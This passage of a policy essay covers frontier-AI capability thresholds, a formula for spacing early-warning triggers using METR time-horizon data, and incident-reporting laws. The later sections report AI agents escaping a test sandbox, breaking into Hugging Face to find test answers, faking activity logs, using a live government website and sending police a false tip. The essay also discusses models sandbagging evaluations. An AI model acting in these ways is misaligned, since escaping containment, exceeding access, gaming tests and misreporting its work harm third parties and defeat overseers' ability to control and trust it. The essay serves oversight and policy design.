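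- They must be measurable.
- There must be at least one tier that the model has not reached.
- The company must outline in advance what safeguards it will need at each tier.
- It must estimate when it will have a model that goes beyond the highest tier its models have reached so far.

The condition that a scale include an unreached tier means a company must extend its scale whenever a model reaches the top tier. OpenAI's Tier 3 for cyberattacks has the same definition as Critical, which Astra has reached, and the May 2026 framework has no higher tier. OpenAI would need to add one to meet this condition for Astra.

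The estimates of timing are the most useful addition for early warning, because they let a company compare how soon it may reach a tier with how long it needs to prepare. For example, a company whose best model is in tier 2 might estimate a 50% chance of having a tier 3 model within six months. If the security for tier 3 takes nine months to build, the company will probably be late even if it starts today. Under the code, companies can give a range of dates or a set of probabilities, but they have to explain their assumptions. The public may never see these estimates, since companies send their full frameworks to the EU's AI Office and have to publish at most a summary.

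Companies must also leave a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin has to allow for the possibility that the model becomes more capable after the assessment, that the tests missed something, or that the safeguards fail. The code does not specify how large it should be. OpenAI treats a threshold as crossed when it cannot rule this out. This is one way to provide a margin, though it deals better with weak tests than with failing safeguards.

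The code does not require a full set of early-warning tiers. A company with only one tier could meet the condition about unreached tiers as long as its model was still below that tier. But the code also requires companies to act when a risk is likely to become unacceptable soon. Together with the estimates of timing, this gives even a company with one tier some duty to prepare.

Manipulation is harder to fit into capability tiers. The code lists it among four risks that signatories must always assess, along with CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and signatories are expected to set tiers for all four. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and sets no levels for it, because it thinks monitoring after release works better than testing beforehand. This may be true of many influence campaigns, which depend more on how people use a model than on how persuasive the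 model is. If so, triggers based on incidents would suit manipulation better than capability tiers.

### The four compared

The number of tiers depends on the area, so the table compares the frameworks on biological weapons, which all three companies cover.

| | Tiers below the top | What triggers them | What follows | Top tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 2 | Tracked level: help with attacks that could do significant harm. Alert threshold: signs that the critical level is close | Tracked level: safeguards and internal approval before release. Alert threshold: expert assessment and a response plan | Help for people with low to medium resources that adds to expected harm on a severe scale |
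| OpenAI | 1 | High: help for novices to make known weapons | Security during development; safeguards before release | Help for experts to create new threats, or making a biological threat without human help |
| Anthropic | 1 | Significant help for people with basic training to make known types of weapon | Filters, access controls and security | Replacing rare experts in developing new weapons |
| EU code | The company decides | Measurable capabilities that the company chooses | Safeguards that the company outlined in advance | The company decides, but the model must not have reached every tier |

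Comparing the number of tiers is misleading because the top tiers don't mark the same level of capability. Google's critical level covers help to attackers with few resources, which is roughly where OpenAI and Anthropic put their lower tiers. Google therefore has two warnings before a model can give an amateur serious help with a weapon of mass destruction, while OpenAI and Anthropic have none that carries a duty. But Google has no separate tier for a model that helps experts invent something worse than existing weapons, a level at which the other two call for wider or stronger protections.

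A good scale for biological weapons would combine the two approaches. It would start with Google's tracked level and alert threshold, continue with help for novices, and put help with entirely new weapons at the top.

### Who chooses the levels

Each company wrote its own scale, tests its own models against it and decides whether they have crossed a threshold. The Michael Dukakis Institute, a think tank in Boston, credits OpenAI with disclosing an unusual amount about Astra, but objects that "Critical" is "OpenAI's threshold, on OpenAI's scale, assessed by OpenAI". Nobody outside the company can tell how "Critical" compares with another developer's levels. The institute wants a public registry of the systems that have crossed significant thresholds, with the evidence for each.

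Other critics doubt that the companies have committed to much. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a 2025 critique, raised concerns about the thresholds, especially for cyberattacks, and noted that OpenAI had not yet worked out its response to the Critical tier. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz describes flexibility as the policy's fundamental design principle and argues that the rewrite broke promises many people had relied on.

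Companies can also relax their response because of what a rival does. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if another lab had already released a similar one. Google can consider whether other public models are just as capable and less well protected. One more such model may add little risk, but if every company reasons this way, the least careful one sets the standard for all of them, and reaching a tier no longer guarantees any particular response.

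The companies mainly reply that no single developer can keep the overall risk low. Anthropic argues that if one company paused while others went ahead with weaker protections, the world could become less safe, because the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. It also says that it can't yet specify in detail which tests will matter for future models, and that the fixed lists of safeguards in its earlier policies proved too rigid. Google similarly argues that securing one company's models does little for society if other companies leave equally capable ones exposed.

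None of the three claims that self-regulation is enough. Anthropic thinks the best solution is probably for third parties to oversee all the relevant developers and judge their safety arguments. OpenAI supports compatible international approaches to measuring capabilities and to deciding when development should slow or stop. GovAI counts company frameworks among the foundations of frontier AI laws in California, New York and the EU.

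This is a good reply to the demand that one company accept strict limits alone, but a weaker defence of companies grading themselves. An outside assessor could check a company's results without slowing it down much or locking in its safeguards years in advance. The experts in Schuett and colleagues' survey, who strongly rejected thresholds set by companies alone, would presumably want at least this outside check.

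Anthropic guarantees an outside review of a risk report if the report covers a model past the automated research threshold and the public version leaves out important information. A trust that helps oversee the company can also request a review at any time. If Anthropic also guaranteed a review at the lower weapons threshold, outsiders would be involved much earlier, and the company would not have to pause anything.

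## How far below the intolerable level to place each trigger

Google gives no figure for the gap between its alert thresholds and its critical levels, and the EU code requires a safety margin without fixing its size. Anyone who knows roughly how fast a capability is growing can work out how large the gap needs to be. It must be large enough for a developer to finish its response before a model reaches the intolerable level, even if the last test ran just before the model crossed the alert threshold and the tests make the model look weaker than it is.

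### The spacing formula

The calculation needs five quantities:

- **K** is the intolerable value of some measure of capability.
- **T** is the time the best models take to double their score on that measure.
- **R** is the time the response takes, from the test result to a working safeguard.
- **I** is the interval between tests.
- **u** is the factor by which tests may understate capability. If a model might really be twice as capable as its score suggests, u is 2.

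The designer works backwards from K. While the company carries out its response, capability grows by a factor of 2^(R/T), so the company has to start when capability is no higher than K divided by that factor. It may also find out late. If capability passes the trigger the day after a test, nobody knows until the next test, and by then capability has grown by a further 2^(I/T). Finally, the score may be too low by a factor of u. Dividing K by all three factors gives the highest safe trigger:

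trigger = K ÷ (u × 2^((R + I)/T))

This is simple arithmetic, not an established standard, and it assumes that capability keeps doubling at a steady rate.

*R* has to include the time people take to decide. A review as slow as the NRC's would add more than eight months by itself. *I* has to include the time needed to run the test.

### A worked example

METR's best-known measure of capability is the time horizon. To calculate it, METR pays professionals to attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which it should succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* stresses that the time horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the model works. Each evaluation takes METR at least one to two weeks.

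Suppose a regulator decides that a time horizon of 200 hours, or five working weeks, is intolerable. This figure is invented, and nobody has shown that harm becomes intolerable at that point. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November 2026 update, puts the doubling time of time horizons at about 3.6 months. Suppose also that the company tests every three months and that its tests may understate capability by a factor of 2.

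If a response takes nine months, the trigger then has to allow for 12 months of growth, including the gap between tests. That is 3.3 doublings, or about tenfold growth. Allowing for the understatement raises this to twentyfold, so the trigger should be set at about 10 hours (200 ÷ 20). The table repeats the calculation for faster responses, and for the doubling time of about seven months that METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, found for the period since 2019.

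| Response (invented) | Time it takes | Trigger if T is 3.6 months | Trigger if T is 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build stronger security against theft | 9 months | 10 hours | 30 hours |
| Vet users and limit access | 3 months | 31 hours | 55 hours |
| Withdraw the model | Almost none | 56 hours | 74 hours |

Even a company that can withdraw a model at once needs a trigger at 56 hours rather than 200, because the model may be well past its last score by the time of the next test.

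The slowest response needs the lowest trigger, whether or not that response is the strictest. Security work takes a long time but affects users little, so it suits a low tier. New laws are harder to place because a law that took two years to pass would need a trigger at a time horizon of about half an hour, and OpenAI's GPT-5 already had one of more than two hours in 2025.

A company can raise its triggers by testing more often, responding faster or improving its tests. Monthly tests would raise the nine-month trigger from 10 hours to about 15, and cutting the response from nine months to three would raise it to 31. If the company could be sure that its tests didn't understate capability at all, the nine-month trigger would rise to 20 hours.

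### How fast capabilities are doubling

The doubling time matters a great deal because it sits in the exponent. A designer who assumed a doubling time of seven months would have put the trigger for a nine-month response at 30 hours. If capability doubled every 3.6 months instead, that trigger could leave only about three months for the response.

The trend has sped up in roughly this way. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. The latest figure is 3.6 months, or about 110 days.

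It may shrink further as AI does more of the research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises a METR study of Anthropic that found capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate is uncertain, ranging from about 1.3 to 3 times as fast. Outsiders can't easily check it because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

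If the doubling time halved from 3.6 months to 1.8, the trigger for a nine-month response would fall from 10 hours to about one, and the trigger for a three-month response from 31 hours to 10. A designer should therefore use a doubling time from the short end of the plausible range and recalculate the triggers whenever new results come in.

The measured trend seems fairly robust. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to complete each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. An error of that size would put the nine-month trigger between 8 and 12 hours, which is an acceptable range.

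The time horizons themselves are less certain. ErnestScribbler found that a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If the regulator sets K using METR's own tasks, K and the scores are wrong by the same factor and the error cancels out. But if security experts decide independently that a dangerous attack takes 200 hours of skilled work, the error remains and u has to cover it.

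Other capabilities may grow at different rates. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that the recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can easily check the answers. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (Ward, Gould and Woodruff) measures how long a task models can complete without writing out their reasoning, an ability that would make dangerous planning harder for monitors to catch. That length has doubled only about once a year. At that rate, a response that takes nine months needs a trigger at a quarter of the intolerable level, compared with a twentieth for METR's software tasks. Applying the 3.6-month figure to biology or manipulation would be a guess.

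### Buffers measured in computing power

Early company policies measured the gap in "effective compute", which combines training compute with model size, the amount of data and algorithmic improvements. In its 2024 framework, Google aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning. It planned warning tests that it was confident a model would set off before coming within one of these intervals of a critical level.

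A buffer equal to the test interval leaves no guaranteed time for a response. Suppose a model is just over six times below the critical level and narrowly misses the warning threshold. By the next test, it could be almost at the critical level. In the formula, this buffer covers I but sets R to zero. Google planned to address this by pausing development or deployment, or by adding measures such as more precise tests, if its safeguards weren't ready. That is a reasonable answer if the company really does stop.

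Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, called for tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute. With that interval and Google's sixfold buffer, a developer would have at least a further 1.5-fold increase in which to respond. If effective compute grows ninefold in a year, as in the earlier example of a normal year's progress, a 1.5-fold increase takes a little over two months. A buffer that covered both Google's sixfold interval and a full nine-month response would need to be about 31-fold.

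Tests scheduled by compute have an advantage over tests scheduled at fixed intervals, such as every three months, because they come sooner if a company starts training larger models more quickly. But compute is only a rough guide to capability, so a company would need to know how its test scores rise with compute before it could convert between a margin measured in compute and one measured in test scores.

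### When a test result is a range

The formula treats a test score as a single number, but a test usually produces a range. Raman and colleagues say developers can check that either the average or the upper end of the confidence interval is below the limit. The upper end is the better choice for an early warning.

Under one of the limits Raman and colleagues propose, a model is an intolerable risk if it raises an attacker's chance of success in a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack by 25 percentage points or more. Suppose 40 volunteers plan a simulated attack with a model's help and another 40 plan one without it. Experts judge that 20 of the plans made with the model would work (50%), compared with 14 of those made without it (35%). The average effect is 15 points, which is under the limit. But with so few volunteers, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −6 to 36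 points, and its upper end is well over the limit.

With 400 volunteers in each group and the same success rates, the interval would run from about 8 to 22 points, and the model would pass under either rule.

The two rules lead to different errors. If the model's true effect is 30 points, it should fail. With 40 volunteers per group, it would pass about a third of trials if the company looked only at the average, but less than 1% if the company used the upper end. If the true effect is 15 points, the model should pass, but under the upper-end rule it would wrongly fail about 85% of trials that size, compared with about 18% of trials with 400 per group. The upper-end rule therefore gives a company that wants to avoid false alarms a reason to pay for a larger trial. If only the average counted, a small, noisy trial would give a dangerous model a better chance of passing than a large one would.

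The same choice arises with time horizons. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that METR estimated the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. With a trigger at 31 hours, Anthropic would have had to act if it used the upper end of the interval, but not if it used the central estimate.

A designer who uses the upper end of the confidence interval should not count the same error again in u. The interval covers chance variation, such as which volunteers or tasks the testers picked. The factor u should cover errors that a larger sample wouldn't fix, such as weak prompts or a model that deliberately underperforms.

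Deliberate underperformance is the hardest error to quantify, because a model that can hide a skill might hide almost all of it. Raman and colleagues suggest basing the trigger on an earlier ability, telling tests from real use. They tentatively set the limit at 60% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing, but admit that a deceptive model could deliberately answer at random to stay below it. Models have also become better at recognising tests, so some may already have reached this trigger.

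### Jumps and poor measures

Capability grows in jumps because companies release models one at a time. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 two and a half months after Opus 4.5, which had a time horizon of about five hours. On the central estimates, the time horizon grew by a factor of 2.4, while a 3.6-month doubling time would have predicted 1.6. The difference would have used up about two months of lead time, but the uncertainty interval was so wide that the real jump could have been close to nothing or much larger.

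A designer can allow for jumps as large as those that have happened before. Dividing the trigger by a further 1.5 would cover this jump and lower the nine-month trigger from 10 hours to about 7. A margin based on past jumps may not cover a larger one.

Equal multiples may not be equal steps in difficulty either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people half an hour were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take them two minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A trigger at ten minutes would give less lead time than the formula predicts, but the triggers in the table are all above half an hour.

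Cotra wonders whether a time horizon stops being meaningful for tasks that take several weeks. People can usually divide long projects into shorter pieces, and a team of AI agents might do the same. In the extreme case, agents that could reliably handle 80-hour tasks could make progress on projects of any length. Cotra doubts that this would fully work but thinks it might work surprisingly well for many software projects. If it did, 200 hours would be too high for K. Setting K at 80 hours would put the nine-month trigger at 4 hours.

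The larger worry is that the measure may not track harm. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria, unlike most real work, and METR found that models do worse on messier tasks. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares estimates based on METR's measure with data from inside AI companies. At an 80% success rate, the estimated task length was 33 times what OpenAI's systems managed in the company's own research, and 41 times the figure for Google. Models are particularly weak at judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

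If dangerous work is as messy as ordinary research, triggers based on time horizons will fire much too early. But some dangerous work probably resembles METR's tasks more closely. An attacker can usually tell at once whether a break-in has worked, and can try again with little effort if it hasn't. A time horizon is therefore a more plausible measure for cyberattacks than for biological attacks, which also take materials and laboratory skill. A regulator would have to set K separately for each danger, based on the steps an attacker would need to complete.

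### Triggers that models have already passed

A wide margin can put a trigger below what current models can do. Kinniment and colleagues report time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new and harder tasks. That is under the 31-hour trigger for a three-month response but well over the 10-hour trigger for a nine-month response.

In that case, the company should treat the trigger as met and start the security work. If its scores are too low by a factor of 2, the best models are really at 54 hours and would reach 200 in a little under seven months. A nine-month response would finish about two months too late. Raising the trigger to 31 hours, so that it is no longer met, would not speed up the response. The company could make up the two months by working faster or by pausing the development of more capable models.

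Some regulators will find a trigger that fires on its first day hard to defend, because it imposes burdens before anyone has seen a model become more dangerous. The formula can't determine whether those burdens are justified, but it shows that a regulator who raises the trigger is assuming a faster response, more accurate tests or slower progress than the designer first expected. The regulator should have evidence for at least one of these.

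Low triggers are also easier to test for, because testers need accurate results only near the trigger, not at the intolerable level. In May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its task set at the time. Those tasks could give a rough reading at 10 hours, but a regulator couldn't have used them to enforce a trigger at 31 hours, let alone a single alarm at 200.

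## Grading incidents, near misses and hazards

Triggers based on test scores catch only the dangers that testers thought to look for. Other dangers come to light when something goes wrong, so regulators also need a scale for events, with a threshold for how serious an event must be to require a report. In mid-2026, AI agents under test at several companies got into outside computer systems. California had the country's first law on reporting such events, but state officials said the best-known case fell below its threshold.

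### From hazard to serious incident

The OECD paper by Perset and Aranda defines an AI incident as an event or series of events in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. The harm can be to people's health, to the running of critical infrastructure, to human rights and certain other legal rights, or to property, communities or the environment. A serious incident involves a death or a serious form of one of these harms. If near misses are graded separately from other hazards, the scale has four levels: hazard, near miss, incident and serious incident.

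The ladder ranks events mainly by the harm they did, which can be misleading. If an AI agent escapes from a test and gets into a hospital's network but happens to stop before changing anything, that is a near miss. It ranks one rung below an incident in which a chatbot recommends the wrong recipe and gives one person a mild allergic reaction, although engineers have far more to learn from the escape.

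A designer can avoid this by giving each event two grades, one for the harm it did and one for the harm that could plausibly have followed. If the higher grade determines who must be told about the event, the hospital escape will get attention while it is still harmless.

### What the laws require companies to report

The EU and the two US states with laws on frontier AI mostly grade events by the harm done. Under the EU's AI Act, a "serious incident" is one in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to at least one of these outcomes:

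- death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Hennis (2026), in *AI Incident Reporting Starts Below The Serious Incident Line*, sets out the deadlines for reporting serious incidents. The provider of a high-risk system has to report within 15 days of becoming aware of the incident, within 10 days if someone has died, and within two days if the incident disrupts critical infrastructure or is a widespread infringement. These duties do not apply yet, but developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk already have to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office on a similar timetable.

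California's law, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), uses the term "critical safety incident" for four kinds of event:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (its trained parameters), changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or injury.
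4. A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

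Developers must report an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The reports are confidential, but the office must publish anonymised summaries every year from 2027.

Only the fourth kind of event can count before anyone is harmed. California drafted earlier triggers but removed them to meet opponents' concerns. *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lists a change that limited some categories of incident to "those that actually result in harm".

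New York did much the same. The version its legislature passed in June 2025 also covered events that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", including the theft or escape of a model's weights, a critical failure of technical controls, and a model acting without a user's request, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. The amended law, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, replaced this list with California's four categories.

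New York kept a shorter deadline of 72 hours, starting when a developer has good reason to believe that an incident has happened. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. This was a bad trade for early warning, because a 15-day deadline for reporting a stolen model would give the state far more notice than a 72-hour deadline that applies only once the theft has injured someone.

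Both state laws apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, argue that this threshold leaves out many AI agents and open models. In June, University of Toronto researchers showed that models anyone can download could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. The developer of an open model usually cannot see how people use it, so Matias and Zhang want reporting to also cover the companies that deploy models.

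### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability with the filters that normally block attacks switched off. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the models escaped their sandbox, an isolated test environment, through a previously unknown flaw. They then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI tools, to look for the test's answers. The attack involved more than 17,000 automated actions within hours. Hugging Face detected and stopped it days before OpenAI traced the attack to its own test.

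Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that about 1,200 agents had found a shared message board and that 700 of them joined the attack. At a hearing on 10 August, an official from California's Office of Emergency Services said the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report.

For the first three categories, this is plainly right. Nobody stole a frontier model's weights, and the damage was far below $1 billion. OpenAI did lose control of its models, but the third category also requires a death or injury, and nobody died or was injured.

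The fourth category is less clear. KQED reads the law as excluding the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the exclusion covers only evaluations designed to elicit the deception itself, and OpenAI had designed its test to elicit hacking. The agents also faked parts of their activity logs, according to Mission Local, which OpenAI had not asked them to do. METR and Redwood Research published their investigation of the agents in late August, after the official had spoken. A regulator could now argue that the faked logs met the definition, but it would also have to show that they revealed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

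A trigger gives little early warning if lawyers can argue for months over whether it has been met. New York's original wording would have fitted the case better, because the agents acted without a user's request and OpenAI's controls had failed.

OpenAI notified the EU authorities, according to GovAI's September policy brief *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. OpenAI's leaders have since called for California's law to be stronger.

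### Where the 2026 events belong on the ladder

Hugging Face was one of several cases in which an agent acted outside its instructions. The table places them on the four rungs.

| Event | Rung | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The flaw in OpenAI's sandbox, before any agent used it | Hazard | It could lead to harm but had not yet done so |
| A model under test at Anthropic files 20 incomplete visa applications on a live US government website (May and August) | Near miss | The government processed none of them, and its systems were not compromised |
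| A model under test at Anthropic sends Philadelphia police a false tip (July) | Near miss | It would be an incident if the police had acted against an innocent person |
| OpenAI's agents use a dormant German wiki and other public sites as a message board (May) | Incident, barely | They interfered with other people's websites but did little damage |
| Models from Anthropic and Meta get into outside organisations' live systems | Incident | They gained unauthorised access to real organisations |
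| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face (July) | Incident | They harmed another company, but no death or serious damage is known |

None of these is clearly a serious incident. The Hugging Face breach comes closest, and would qualify if it turns out that the agents seriously damaged the company or its customers. Hennis concludes that the wiki falls well short of the AI Act's definition. Mission Local reports that California's law did not cover the wiki or the intrusions by Anthropic's and Meta's models.

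Anthropic described four intrusions in its September 2026 paper *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

The visa applications are a borderline near miss, because incomplete forms could hardly have done serious harm. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, explains that the model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of the form. When the copy failed to load, it found and used the real website. This failure matters more than the forms themselves, because the same mistake on a site that handles payments or prescriptions could do a lot of damage.

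California's 15-day reporting deadline starts when a developer discovers an incident, so it doesn't limit how long discovery can take. Anthropic's model sent the police tip in July, but the company noticed only in late September and told the police in early October. Even if the law had covered this event, the two months before Anthropic noticed would not have counted toward the deadline. A reporting deadline therefore needs to come with a duty to monitor agents closely enough to notice what they do.

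### Ten incidents and eight criteria

Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, built a more sensitive scale and tried it on ten incidents. Their scale has three outcomes. "Escalate" means that an incident needs international coordination, "alert" means that other countries should get information or support, and "discard" means that no international response is necessary. An assessor works through eight criteria in order:

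1. **Causation.** Did AI help cause the incident, and how confident is the assessor?
2. **Scope.** Do existing rules exclude this kind of case, such as military use?
3. **Immediate escalation.** Did a model help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did someone steal its weights, or did the developer lose control of it? If so, the incident escalates whether or not anyone has been harmed.
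4. **Pattern.** Does it share a cause with other recent incidents? If so, the assessor grades them together.
5. **Harm.** What kind of harm has occurred, and is it at least level 4 ("severe") on a five-level scale?
6. **Spread.** Does containing it require more than one country?
7. **Irreversibility.** Does permanent damage in one country affect others?
8. **Near miss.** Did a narrowly avoided incident reveal a weakness that other systems or countries share?

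These were the results:

| Incident | Outcome |
|---|---|
| State-sponsored hackers linked to China use Anthropic's Claude to speed up spying on critical infrastructure | Escalate |
| Thousands of users make sexualised images of real people, including minors, with the chatbot Grok | Escalate |
| Researchers find an exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, with 1.5 million access tokens | Alert |
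| Chatbot users suffer psychological harm, with reports of hospitalisations and deaths | Escalate |
| An AI coding agent publicly attacks a software maintainer who rejected its work | Alert |
| Indian police stop an alleged plot to use the poison ricin; any role for AI is unconfirmed | Discard |
| The Israeli military reportedly uses AI to identify targets | Discard |
| OpenAI allegedly fails to warn the authorities about a user who later carries out a school shooting | Discard |
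| Russian military intelligence funds influence campaigns that use AI-generated news | Escalate |
| A network of websites seeds AI training data with Russian disinformation | Escalate |

The scale worked best for distinct, severe events with a clear link to AI. The spying campaign qualified for escalation immediately under criterion 3. The Moltbook exposure did little actual harm (level 2 or 3), but it qualified under the near-miss criterion because it could have reached level 4 or 5 if criminals had found the database first.

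All three discards follow from the rules, but two of them are awkward for an early-warning system. The ricin case fails the first criterion because nobody has confirmed that AI was involved. Confirmation can take months, though, and early notice is most useful for chemical and biological plots. A "hold" outcome would be better than a discard because it would keep such a case open while investigators looked for evidence. In the school shooting, AI was not part of the cause, but the company's own monitoring had reportedly flagged the user. If so, the monitoring worked but nobody passed the warning on, which other developers would want to know.

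Gomez and colleagues report that the two cases of widespread harm to individuals escalated because assessors graded the small harms together. Neither case reached level 4 in any single category of harm, they report, because the severity scale has no good descriptions of psychological distress or lost dignity. Both scored level 3 in several categories, but the scale has no rule for adding up those scores. The escalations therefore seem to rest on the assessors' judgement that the total harm was severe, and another team might have decided differently.

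Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that ten incidents is a small sample, and the two Russian cases overlap. The sample also includes only incidents that were already notable, so the test can show where a scale misses something important but gives little evidence of how many false alarms the scale would raise in an ordinary month.

Gomez and colleagues conclude that existing laws have four design faults: they apply only once harm is confirmed, they assess incidents one at a time, they set thresholds that companies cannot easily test, and they treat every harm as a distinct event.

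### Reporting before anyone is hurt

A developer may know that its model helped someone with a weapon, or that a thief has copied the weights, but it usually won't see what happens next. The police might find a victim without knowing that AI was involved. If the law requires a report only when a company can see both the cause and the harm, it's possible that nobody will ever have to report.

Gomez and colleagues would require a report before any harm occurs when three conditions hold: there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without intervention, and no single party can see both the danger and its result.

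The idea of reporting an event before it causes serious harm is taken from the World Health Organization's International Health Regulations. Under these rules, a government must report even one case of certain diseases, including smallpox, SARS and new strains of influenza that infect people. It doesn't wait for a death or for evidence that the disease is spreading, because by then the best chance to contain an outbreak may have passed.

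A list like this suits events that are rare and easy to recognise. Theft of model weights fits well because it is a clear-cut event. "Loss of control" would need a tighter definition, because companies would have to send notifications very often if it covered every agent that ignored an instruction.

California's law is even weaker in this respect than Gomez and colleagues suggest. They quote it as covering theft of model weights that leads to death, injury or property damage, but that wording comes from the chapter that protects whistleblowers. The chapter on companies' duty to report leaves out property damage, so if a thief used a stolen model to do $900 million of damage without hurting anyone, the developer would not have to report the theft.

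### Pooling small incidents with one cause

At the peak, Grok produced about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images of people per hour. Gomez and colleagues think each image might score level 2 or 3, while the millions together reach level 4 or 5. California's thresholds apply to "a single incident", so small harms from separate incidents don't count together as a catastrophe, however many there are.

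The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) already requires banks and other financial firms to combine computer failures that share a root cause. One of its criteria for a major incident is a cost of more than €100,000. Five failures that cost €30,000 each would individually fall below that threshold, but if the same faulty software caused all five, the firm has to treat them as a single €150,000 failure.

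Gomez and colleagues would group AI incidents by three kinds of shared cause: a technical fault, a model capability, or the context in which people use the model. Each kind would have its own time window.

The events of 2026 are a good case for pooling evidence across companies. In the visa applications, the four Anthropic intrusions and the Hugging Face breach, a model under test continued its task in someone else's live system. None was a serious incident, but together they suggest that test environments across the industry did not contain the models. An assessor who saw only one company's events would have had less reason to think so.

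Pooling reports is hard to organise because somebody has to collect them from competing companies. Even pooled reports would miss some cases. Intelligence analysts, journalists and media auditors uncovered the Russian campaigns, and Gomez and colleagues note that data from AI developers would not have revealed them.

### Thresholds that a company can test

Some legal triggers are too vague for an engineer to apply. To know whether a model has breached "obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights", a company would have to list all those obligations, decide what counts as a breach of each, and work out how to detect each breach in its data. California's thresholds are clear, but they are so high that a lot of harm falls below them. Gomez and colleagues give the example of a cyber breach that affects 10,000 people and causes documented psychological harm. It could go unreported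 because it neither seriously injures more than 50 people nor causes $1 billion of damage.

DORA's thresholds fall in between. They include:

- more than 10% of users, or more than 100,000 clients, affected
- a disruption of more than 24 hours
- effects in two or more EU countries
- a cost of more than €100,000

A company can check all of these within days, and none requires a death. California's damage threshold is roughly 10,000 times DORA's. DORA covers ordinary failures at banks, while California's law covers catastrophes, but a scale with several tiers could use both thresholds, one near the bottom and one at the top.

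The figures would need adjusting for AI. A popular chatbot can affect 100,000 people in minutes, so trivial faults would trigger a threshold based only on the number of users affected. The threshold would work better combined with a minimum level of harm.

Gomez and colleagues also want severity to depend on who is affected. A chatbot that reinforces a delusion does more harm to someone with psychosis than to someone who is only curious. Developers already estimate users' ages and look for signs of mental illness, but they do not use this information when they grade incidents.

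### Alarms for standing conditions

The hardest harms to report are standing conditions, low-level harms that continue across many people without a single identifiable event. OpenAI has disclosed that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, roughly 500,000 people, show possible signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts, though this does not mean that ChatGPT caused them. Anthropic analysed 1.5 million conversations and found a severe potential to undermine the user's judgement or agency in fewer than one in 1,000, but the share rose between late 2024 and late 2025.

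Some harms are ongoing and involve no distinct event. A trigger based on whether such a harm exists would fire permanently, and people would soon ignore it, while a trigger that waits for a distinct event would never fire. Gomez and colleagues propose raising the alarm when the harm's rate, severity or distribution changes abnormally. Banks do this with fraud, expecting some losses every month and investigating when losses exceed a set tolerance.

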